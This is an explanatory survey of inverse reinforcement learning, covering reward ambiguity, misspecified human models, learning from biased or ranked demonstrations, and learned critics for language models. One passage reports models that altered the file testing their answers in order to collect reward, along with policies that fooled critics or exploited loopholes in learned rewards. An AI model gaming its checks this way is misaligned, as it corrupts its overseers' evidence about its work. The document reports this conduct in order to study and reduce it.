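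A realistic explanation of human behaviour has to include the size of every bias in people's planning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that any sensible explanation must include so much of this detail that it is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. The results on simplicity also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, because a contrived language could give the true explanation the shortest description.

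The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such explanations to scientific theories that make identical predictions. Evidence never changes the relative probability of two such theories. This doesn't affect prediction, but it matters a great deal when a robot has to act for the porter, because the explanations call for opposite actions.

### Why complete data would not be enough

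In the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for a simplified person in a toy world.

A perfectly accurate model of the porter would only reproduce the porter's behaviour, mistakes included. To do better, the robot must know which actions were mistakes, and the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, doesn't identify them. The robot also needs a model of the porter's errors, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought". Christiano expects that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals would be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.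 A principled account of what the brain optimises would most likely settle on something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a robot to maximise.

Asking the porter doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the table already contains everything the porter would say, including an apology for waking somebody. To treat the apology as evidence of a mistake, the learner must assume that people's apologies reflect what they want, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the table. People's accounts of their own values can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed the answers.

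Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts these models will work for designing a city or running a company. A porter's choice of corridor resembles the driving case, which is why the perfectly wrong porter seems absurd.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and propose building such assumptions into the learner. They call these assumptions normative because they specify what should count as approximately rational behaviour or a plausible reward.

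Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. Assuming that the porter usually does better than chance rules out the perfectly wrong planner, and assuming that they would change routes if their wants changed rules out pure habit. Once a specific behavioural model is assumed, the methods that use several environments become useful again. They can also test the model. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, behaviour in two sufficiently different situations fits either one reward, up to a constant, or none, and if none fits, the model is wrong. A model that passes may still be wrong, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward passes every such test.

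Systematic errors require more detailed assumptions, and people disagree about what to assume. A short general procedure that turned a person's policy into a sensible account of their wants and mistakes would refute Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture, and solving Christiano's toy case would be a first step towards one. Without such a procedure, designers can check whether the assumptions that reasonable people would defend all lead the robot to the same actions. If so, the robot can act without knowing which assumptions are right. Otherwise, somebody has to choose among them, and how much harm a slightly wrong choice does depends on how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model of the person's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies both this sensitivity and how ambiguous behaviour leaves the reward.

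## How much a wrong model of the expert distorts the reward

Suppose the porter wrongly believes that the short corridor takes 5 minutes instead of 2. The porter then scores the short way at −5 − w and the long way at −3, so the long way looks better by w + 2. If the porter takes the long way on nine trips in ten, then at β = 1, w + 2 = 2.2 and w is 0.2. A learner that assumes the porter knows the corridor solves w − 1 = 2.2 instead and gets w = 3.2. A robot using that estimate takes the long way and scores −3 per trip, although the short way would score −2.2.

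In the table, the porter's belief varies while the nine-to-one split of trips stays the same. Each minute of error in the porter's belief adds exactly 1 to the error in w, but the robot's choice stays correct until the error is large enough to change it.

| Porter's belief about the short corridor | True w | Inferred w | Error in w | Robot's loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (correct) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
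| 3 minutes | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4.3 minutes | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 minutes | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.8 |

Researchers have been fairly optimistic about misspecification when they measured the error in the weights, but pessimistic when they asked whether the learned reward still ranks policies correctly.

### Measuring the error in the weights

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) defines the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. It defines the model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's real action probabilities and those the learner's model predicts.

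Hong and colleagues' first theorem is discouraging for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any behavioural model, there is a possible expert who stays as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, and whose favourite actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The person picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. But only when θ is near 0, this person has an odd fondness for numbers extremely close to 1. The favoured interval is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. They consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions.

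Their second theorem rules out quirks of this kind by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. If θ̃ is the inferred parameter and θ* the true one, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL(expert ‖ model),

where KL is the model error under the true reward, averaged over the states the expert visits. The learner picks the parameters that make the demonstrations most likely. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood must drop by at least c/2 times the squared distance on the way from there to the true parameters. With plenty of data the drop can't exceed the divergence, since no parameters predict the expert better than the expert's own probabilities do.

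For the porter who believes the time is 5 minutes, the divergence is 0.77 and the curvature of the learner's model is at least 0.09 between the two values of w. The same argument limits the error in w to about 4.1, and the actual error is 3. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the limit on the error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less popular as a parameter rises and later becomes popular again. Hong and colleagues give a simple example, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. Someone who goes up could have either of two very different rewards, and a slight error in the model can switch the estimate from one to the other.

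They also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If the expert has false beliefs about the dynamics, it is at most

2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and Δ the largest error in the expert's beliefs about what an action leads to. A similar bound covers experts who are more short-sighted than the learner assumes. The constants are too large to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ at 0.98, as in their own grid experiments, a belief error of 0.01 already gives a limit of 750.

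The experiments are therefore more informative than these limits. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of moves went astray. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

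The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner inferred the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged their thrusters or had not finished training. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers mixed more of this policy into the learner's behavioural model, the error in the inferred position fell. The result is encouraging, but the test data came from the imitation policy rather than from the people. Every experiment also inferred a single number, which leaves little room for the ambiguities that can arise when inferring a full reward function.

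### Measuring the ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. A learner that assumes a faultless expert has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert still gets the best policies right whenever the expert tries every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. The porter who believes the figure is 4 minutes meets this condition, because the long way is better and the porter takes it more often, but the porter who believes it is 5 minutes does not.

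The full ranking is right only if the expert really is Boltzmann-rational, but the learner may have the wrong β. A wrong β scales all differences in reward by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking in the building where the learner watched the expert. In the earlier example, a wrong β changed the porter's w from 3.2 to 2.1 because the learner held the penalty for a minute at 1, and the ranking changed only in a different hospital.

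None of the standard models tolerates any error in the dynamics or the discount factor. But this analysis treats a nearly correct ranking of policies as a failure, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between rewards. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which removes whatever cannot affect the ranking, and then scales the result to length 1. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the distance between these scaled versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two rewards. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is a small share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and a large distance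 guarantees that some choice of policies produces a large loss.

Let f be the rule by which the learner thinks rewards produce behaviour, and g the rule that the expert really follows. The learner's model is ε-robust to this error if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.

Here R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is the reward the learner infers. The definition also requires that the model be accurate to within ε when it is correct, that it be able to explain every policy the expert might produce, and that f and g differ.

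Measured by STARC distance, a tiny error in the model of the expert can lead to a large error in the reward. A porter with w = 1.01 takes the long way on 50.25% of trips, and one with w = 0.99 on 49.75%. A quirk that shifts the porter's habits by half a percentage point can therefore make the learner infer the opposite ranking, which gives a STARC distance of 1. Yet the squared error in w is only 0.0004, and the robot loses only 0.01 points per trip, equivalent to less than a second of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever behaviour depends continuously on the reward, for any ε below 1, some arbitrarily small change in behaviour leads to an error larger than ε.

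They proved that fixing the size of the rewards doesn't help, because the problem isn't limited to rewards close to zero. Rewards of −3 and −3.01, for example, leave the porter almost indifferent. It would help to know that the porter is not indifferent. If w were at least 0.5 away from 1, porters on either side would differ by at least 24 percentage points in how often they take the long way, and a small quirk could not make one look like the other.

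The theorem about discount factors relies on potential shaping, which is harmless only while the discount factor stays the same. In the earlier three-state example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the porter's is 0.89. A bonus of 180 points for entering the short corridor and a penalty of 200 for leaving it cancel at 0.9, but at 0.89 they add 2 points to the short way, just enough to make it score higher than the long way. The theorem covers any error in the discount factor, however small, and rules out every guarantee with ε below 0.5. But a smaller error needs a larger bonus to do damage, and the bonus here is already huge compared with the true rewards, which lie between −4 and −1.

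Errors in the learner's model of the dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose the learner thinks every step on a grid lands where the expert aims, but a step to the right actually lands straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for any of these landings. A second gives −1 for landing straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step to the right, so if they treat the other directions symmetrically, the expert behaves the same way under either. If steps landed as intended, the first reward would favour going right and the second would favour going left.

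### Why the verdicts differ

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between reward parameters, which Hong and colleagues measure, may not reflect what matters, because two rewards can be close together and rank policies in opposite orders, or far apart and rank them identically. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and rely on log-concavity without establishing when to expect it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations. They chose to measure parameters because the learner may use its reward in an unknown environment, where the dynamics could magnify any small disagreement.

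The theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound the average error within a family of rewards in which behaviour identifies the right one. Skalse and Abate look for the worst pair of rewards, usually among all possible ones, and a model fails their test if even one pair is bad. They point out that such a model might still work for most rewards, and that excluding implausible rewards could remove some of the bad pairs, provided the true reward is not excluded. A learner that knows w is the only unknown could never infer a bonus of 180 for entering a corridor. But that knowledge would not have protected it from the porter's false belief, which causes a loss of 0.8 per trip without any contrived reward.

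### Building the mistakes into the model

A learner can correct for an expert's false belief if it can measure that belief. Suppose the patients move out for a week, so w is temporarily 0. At β = 1, a porter who knows the corridors would then take the long way on 27% of trips, while one who believes the short corridor takes 5 minutes would take the long way on 88%. Once the learner knows what the porter believes, it can infer from the original trips that w is 0.2.

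Reddy and colleagues watch people perform tasks with known rewards, find the beliefs about the dynamics that make those actions most likely, and use these beliefs to interpret behaviour whose purpose is unknown. The method needs known tasks with several different targets, because with only one, the learner could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the target. When the researchers tried to estimate beliefs and rewards together, the results were much worse, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone is not enough to tell mistakes from goals.

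In a spacecraft game, 12 participants played as though gravity were weaker than it was. A program used an estimate of their beliefs to infer where each person was trying to go, then chose the control that would actually take them there. With its help, they landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The improvement is good evidence that the estimate of their beliefs was at least partly accurate.

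Other mistakes come from temptation. In the model that Evans and colleagues use, a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Thirty days later, they change their mind. A naive planner does not foresee such changes, so they take a route to the vegetarian café that passes the doughnut shop, and stop there instead. A sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Like the naive planner, the porter might set out for the long corridor but turn into the short one on reaching its entrance.

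Evans and colleagues infer the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness together. Several explanations often fit the data. Someone who takes a roundabout route to the café may be avoiding doughnuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. People asked to explain these routes gave much the same explanations. After seeing the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% of 50 people thought it preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. Agreement between the model and people does not prove that either is right about what someone wants.

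Researchers would have to write a separate model for each such bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data instead. One of their algorithms trains a neural network to imitate planning, using examples of known rewards and the policies people followed. To interpret a new person, it adjusts the reward until the network's predicted policy matches that person's policy, which must be known in full. Hong and colleagues summarise the work as showing that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge.

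Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied learners that are wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate report that such errors can be catastrophic. A porter who hasn't heard that the short corridor has reopened always goes the long way, and a learner that thinks the porter had a choice of routes raises its estimate of w after each trip.

A bias can be useful if the learner accounts for it, and doing so helps most in the same situations where missing the bias does most harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person who can go for either of two rewards at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. But an observer that mistakes the optimist for a rational person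 will conclude that the reward is worth the danger.

### Learning the link between behaviour and reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the person's decisions. The training data are examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. One part of the network condenses the demonstrations into a short code for the task, and the other uses the code to predict the reward in any state. The person does not have to attempt the task and could point instead.

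As the data grow, the predictions converge on the average reward among people who behave in the observed way. Maximising this average gives the best expected return, as it does in Bayesian IRL. Suppose some porters take the long way on nine trips in ten. Half of them know the corridor and have a w of 3.2, while the other half believe it takes 5 minutes and have a w of 0.2. The network predicts 1.7 for all of them, so the robot goes the long way, which is the best choice on average but wrong for half of them. The proof of convergence assumes that the examples come from the same population as the people the learner will serve, that the network can represent the right answer, and that the labelled states cover every part of the environment.

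In simulation, a program indicated a target to a robot arm by circling a consistently wrong position. On a scale where 1 means being at the target throughout and 0 means being no closer than at the start, the arm averaged 0.93 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. An arm trained on the true reward averaged 0.96. With only 80 tasks and 1,000 labels each, the arm still scored 0.79. Standard imitation methods scored below zero, but they had no labels and could not detect that the demonstrations were misleading. Lifting and moving an object required more data, and when the labels did not cover regions that the arm might explore, it could exploit loopholes in the learned reward. The experiment involved no human behaviour, and for a real task somebody would have to know the rewards for thousands of situations in advance.

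### Combining several imperfect experts

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also do without a behavioural model. They ask only for a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Let d_k be demonstrator k's occupancy measure, or discounted visit frequencies, and let r list the rewards. A reward stays in consideration only if, for every demonstrator,

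max over all policies d of (r · d) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k.

These constraints can be handled with linear programming, as can Ng and Russell's condition for a faultless expert. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards that satisfy the constraints.

The porter who takes the long way on nine trips in ten falls short of the best policy by 0.1(w − 1) points per trip if w is above 1, and by 0.9(1 − w) if it is below. If the true w is 0.2, the shortfall is 0.72. Declaring ε = 0.72 allows any w between 0.2 and 8.2. If a colleague takes the short way on nine trips in ten and falls short by at most 0.1, w also cannot exceed 1.11, so it must lie between 0.2 and 1.11.

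The method needs accurate limits. If someone declared a limit of 0.3 for the first porter, w would have to lie between 0.67 and 1.11, which excludes the true value. There would be no warning, because w = 1 always remains possible. At that value the routes are equally good, so nobody can fall short. Kim and colleagues face the same problem in general, since a constant reward satisfies every constraint. They therefore choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor.

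They measure success by how suboptimal the truly best policy, d*, could look under any reward left in the set. Their first recovery theorem covers demonstrators who are good between them. If some weighted mixture of the demonstrators has visit frequencies d and an average limit ε, then this gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the differences in visit frequency. The gap is small if the mixture closely resembles the best policy and its limit is low.

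The second theorem can hold even if every demonstrator is bad, provided they are varied enough. Suppose that under a wrong reward r̃, d* falls short of the best policy by more than δ. Suppose there is also a reward r′ under which d* is optimal and some demonstrator k falls short by nearly the full limit, at least ε_k − δ. Finally, suppose that changing from r′ to r̃ increases the return of d* more than that of the demonstrator. Under r̃, the demonstrator then trails d* by more than ε_k − δ, and d* trails the best policy by more than δ. Together these exceed ε_k, so the constraint eliminates r̃. If every such reward is eliminated in this way by some demonstrator, the gap is at most δ. The limits must therefore be tight as well as valid, because a limit that is far too high eliminates nothing and one that is too low can exclude the true reward.

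Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could carry the traveller elsewhere. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the best policy fell short under the learned reward, where 0 is ideal.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
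|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method infers a high reward for whatever the demonstrators do often. When each portal has 19 demonstrators who ignore it and one who uses it correctly, the inferred reward reflects the behaviour of the 19. Under Kim and colleagues' method, one demonstrator's knowledge can rule out a reward that fits all the others.

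They found a similar difference when they trained a small language model on examples from five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With examples from all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

In the grid, the experimenters set every limit to 0.1. Outside a simulation, calculating a demonstrator's shortfall requires the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but that requires some other way to judge performance. The ward sister might be able to say that a porter's routes are never more than a minute worse than they should be. Methods that learn from ranked demonstrations need less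 information, since she would only have to say which porter is better.

### A test that could settle the dispute

Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic theorems establish how often small modelling errors cause large losses with real people and realistic rewards. An experiment could measure this by paying people to make deliveries in a simulated hospital. The experimenters would set how much they pay for speed, quiet and several other things, so they would know the true weights. The learner would infer the weights with a series of behavioural models, each predicting the participants better than the last, and its robot would then work in hospitals with different corridors. If the robot's losses fell steadily as the models improved, improving models of human behaviour would be a reliable way to learn better rewards. If losses stayed high even with a model that predicted people almost perfectly,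 Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a practical problem.

Skalse and Abate outline an analysis in which the true reward comes from a known distribution and the learner only has to be nearly right with high probability. Hong and colleagues expect a bound like theirs to hold under a condition weaker than log-concavity. A proof that ordinary human biases satisfy such a condition, with the error measured by how much it changes the ranking of policies, would answer most of the objections to their result.

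## Whether a learned reward takes the learner beyond its teacher

A porter with w = 3 who takes the long corridor on nine trips in ten averages −3.2 points per trip, and so does a robot that copies the porter faithfully. A robot that infers any w above 1 from those trips always takes the long corridor and averages −3 points per trip. It beats the porter because it never takes the worse route. Its estimate of w can be far from 3, since the learned reward only has to rank two routes that the porter has already demonstrated.

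The bigger gains would come from strategies the expert never tried. Suppose the hospital installs a goods lift after the demonstrations. The lift takes a minute and a half and disturbs nobody, so a reward based only on minutes and disturbances scores it at −1.5, and the robot uses it on every trip. But if the lift shakes the samples and spoils some of them, the reward is wrong because it leaves out spoilage. Neither corridor had that problem, so the demonstrations gave the learner no reason to include it. To gain from new options, the learner needs a reward that is accurate even for options the demonstrations didn't cover.

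### A guarantee from knowing what is good

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire showed that a learner can sometimes be certain of beating the expert without knowing the reward weights. Abbeel and Ng's learner matches the expert's feature expectations μ_E because each weight could be positive or negative, so any departure from the expert's totals might do harm. Syed and Schapire assume instead that the learner knows which features are good. If more of every feature is better, the weights are non-negative, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy π that achieves

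v = max over π of min over w of (w·μ(π) − w·μ_E).

The value v is never negative, because the learner can always match the expert. If v is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least v under every permitted set of weights.

Suppose the robot knows that delays and disturbances are both bad, but not how bad. The porter averages 2.9 minutes and 0.1 disturbances per trip, and the robot can reduce one only by increasing the other, so v is 0 and it copies the porter's mixture. Now suppose the porter stops to chat for half a minute on every long trip, which raises the average time to 3.35 minutes. A robot that always takes the long corridor without stopping saves 0.35 minutes and 0.1 disturbances per trip, so it does better whatever w is.

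To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire set up a game between the learner and an opponent that chooses the weights. In each round, the opponent moves weight towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert, and the learner finds the best policy for the new weights. At the end, the learner picks one of the policies it found at random and follows it. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

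The improvement depends on somebody telling the learner which features are good, because the demonstrations don't contain that knowledge. The guarantee covers only those features, so it would not stop the robot from using the lift.

### Ranked demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw, because the learner mistakes poor execution for a preference. Their method, T-REX, needs several demonstrations and a rough ranking of them. It trains a reward model on pairs of demonstrations, treating the higher-ranked one in each pair as preferred, and the learner then maximises the reward given by that model.

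Suppose a clumsy porter woke six, four and two patients on three nights, and a ward sister ranks those nights from worst to best. The ranking shows a learner that waking fewer patients is better, so it can aim to wake none, which the porter never achieved. Without the ranking, the learner would have to explain why anyone would want to wake about four patients a night. The same reasoning can also mislead the learner. If the sister ranks cart trips at 3, 4 and 5 km/h and likes the fastest best, the learner may try 15 km/h and tip the cart over at a corner.

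On Atari games, T-REX learned from a few mediocre ranked demonstrations without access to the score. Brown (2020) reports in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it outscored the demonstrator in seven of eight games, counting the best of three training runs for each game. It also beat both a form of behaviour cloning and Ho and Ermon's method in seven of eight. Across Atari and simulated robots, Brown and colleagues found that it often more than doubled the score of the best demonstration. It worked despite errors in the ranking, and it could also learn from watching another program practise if later attempts were assumed to be better.

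These learners surpassed their teachers, but the teachers were weak, and the person who ranked the demonstrations supplied information that the demonstrations lacked. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removes the need for that person. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone's actions, assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. A clone of the porter takes the long corridor on 90% of trips. This falls to 70% if half of its choices are random, and to 50% if all of them are. With w = 3, the three versions score −3.2, −3.6 and −4, so the assumed ranking is correct, and the learner can infer that it should never take the short corridor. The assumed ranking would be reversed for a porter who did worse than chance.

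The D-REX paper also proves a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. A simple condition of this kind is easy to derive. Suppose the learned reward is within η of the true reward at every step. Any policy's return under the two rewards then differs by at most η/(1 − γ). The learner may overrate its own policy by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so its true return is at most 2η/(1 − γ) below the best possible return, J*. It is therefore certain to beat an expert whose return J_E satisfies

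J* − J_E > 2η/(1 − γ).

The porter falls 0.2 points per trip short of the best policy, so the learned reward has to be accurate to within 0.1 points for the learner to surpass the porter. A porter who chose corridors at random would fall short by a whole point, and the learner could surpass that porter even with an error of almost 0.5. Better experts are therefore harder to surpass, which is one reason to be careful about generalising from mediocre Atari players. The reward also has to be accurate wherever the learner's policy leads, which may be far from any demonstration.

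### A critic that looks for the expert's answer

Developers of language models have recently started using learned rewards for tasks where they have expert answers but no verifier (a program that can check whether an answer is right). A model trained on such a reward might beat one trained to imitate the expert, match one trained with a verifier, or surpass the expert. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

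*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that adapts Ho and Ermon's contest between learner and classifier. One language model plays both parts. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a point for picking correctly, and the policy earns a point when the critic picks its answer by mistake. On the mathematical tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55 points and the policy 0.6. The critic therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure, so the policy does not learn from guesses. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of past answers, because without them the policy kept returning to old ways of fooling the critic that the critic could no longer detect.

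Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. In the third task, the model writes a poem to a prompt, and GPT-5 chooses between that poem and a human poet's. The last row of the table gives the score at which the model would match its expert.

| | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred, 7 billion |
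|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Copying the expert | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| True verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |
| Level with the expert | 100% | 100% | 50% |

### Better than a copy

RARO beat copying on every task, partly because the demonstrations contained answers without the reasoning behind them. The copying model therefore had no examples of how to search for a solution, but the RARO model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. When the RARO model could write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, its Countdown score rose to 61.3%, while the copying model's score stayed at 40.7%.

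Comparing a learned reward with copying is fairer when the demonstrations include the reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this comparison with three models and three sets of questions. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score the reasoning at every token, at one token in fifteen, or only at the end of each attempt. The version that scores only the end beat copying in seven of nine cases. It was ahead by about 14 to 16 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the scientific and medical questions, it ranged from 3.9 points behind to 1.7 points ahead. The main comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so part of the large gap on GSM8K may exist because copying made capable models worse.

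A learned reward can also do things that a copy can't. Fanconi and colleagues had each model answer every question 16 times and used the reward to pick one answer, which beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. Rewards learned with other models, often on other sets of questions, also helped in all 18 combinations tested, which is some evidence that learned rewards transfer. But training with a reward that scored every token could fail. One model trained this way scored 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% for copying.

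*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a much simpler reward in a method called PARED. The method describes each answer with eight numbers: its length, its mix of five topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to learn to tell expert answers from the model's own, and its output is the reward. The experts were language models, despite the paper's title. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote separate answers for adults and for children, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned from them. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to its answers before training, excluding ties.

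| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Copying, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, the learned reward worked best after copying. Eight numbers are too few to specify what a good answer should contain, but a model can learn much of that by copying. Training on the reward then corrects the model's own answers, which copying never does. The demonstrations also showed how to balance the eight features. When Wiliński and colleagues simply maximised the ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness after copying, the figure fell to 73.8%, lower than with copying alone.

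Copying first did not always help, however. Without length among the features, the learned reward reached 84.6% with or without copying. On a second set of prompts, it did better without copying (71.7%) than after it (66.6%). With a different model, copying and then directly maximising the two ratings reached 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for the learned reward. The evidence therefore supports using a learned reward in addition to copying, or instead of it when demonstrations are few, but it doesn't establish which approach is best.

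### Nearly as good as a verifier

RARO came within about 3 points of a true verifier on Countdown and 9 points on DeepMath. In Fanconi and colleagues' tests, the verifier did better in all nine cases, but by only 1 to 3 points on GSM8K when the critic scored just the end of each attempt.

These critics rely heavily on the correct final answers in the demonstrations. On DeepMath, RARO's critic is given the correct final answer alongside the model's, so it can do much of a verifier's work by checking whether the two match. R-AIRL uses the same check, counting an attempt as good if its final answer matches the expert's. When Fanconi and colleagues removed this check, a smaller model's GSM8K score dropped from 56% to 31%. Demonstrations can therefore largely replace a verifier if each one ends in a short, correct answer that the model's answer can be checked against.

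Fixing bugs in programs is a harder test, because many different repairs can be right. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to distinguish programmers' repairs from a model's, judging each repair separately. Training with the critic alone led the model to make small edits, as programmers do, but did not make its repairs more accurate. A repair's correctness is much harder to see in the code than its style.

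The VARL method therefore combines the critic with a verifier. If an answer passes the verifier's tests, its reward is the critic's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. Otherwise, the reward is zero. Among answers that pass, a complete rewrite might get 0.1 and a small, human-looking repair 0.5. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the programmers' own. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite programs from scratch.

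The critic can also protect against a faulty verifier. In one version of Countdown, the model could earn its reward by altering the file that tested its answer. Models that first copied demonstrations and then trained on the verifier alone did this more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for departing from the copied behaviour. With VARL, models did it 1% of the time and correct solutions rose from 20% to 60%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the critic learned to associate it with the model's output and scored it lower.

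### Past the expert

Such a critic penalises differences from the expert's work, which makes it safer but also works against surpassing the expert. As in Ho and Ermon's method, training ideally ends when the critic can't distinguish the learner's work from the expert's. A poem better than anything the poets had written would differ from their work, and a critic that detected the difference would score the poem lower, just as it does with cheating. The learner can still improve in ways the critic doesn't detect, but the reward doesn't encourage it to.

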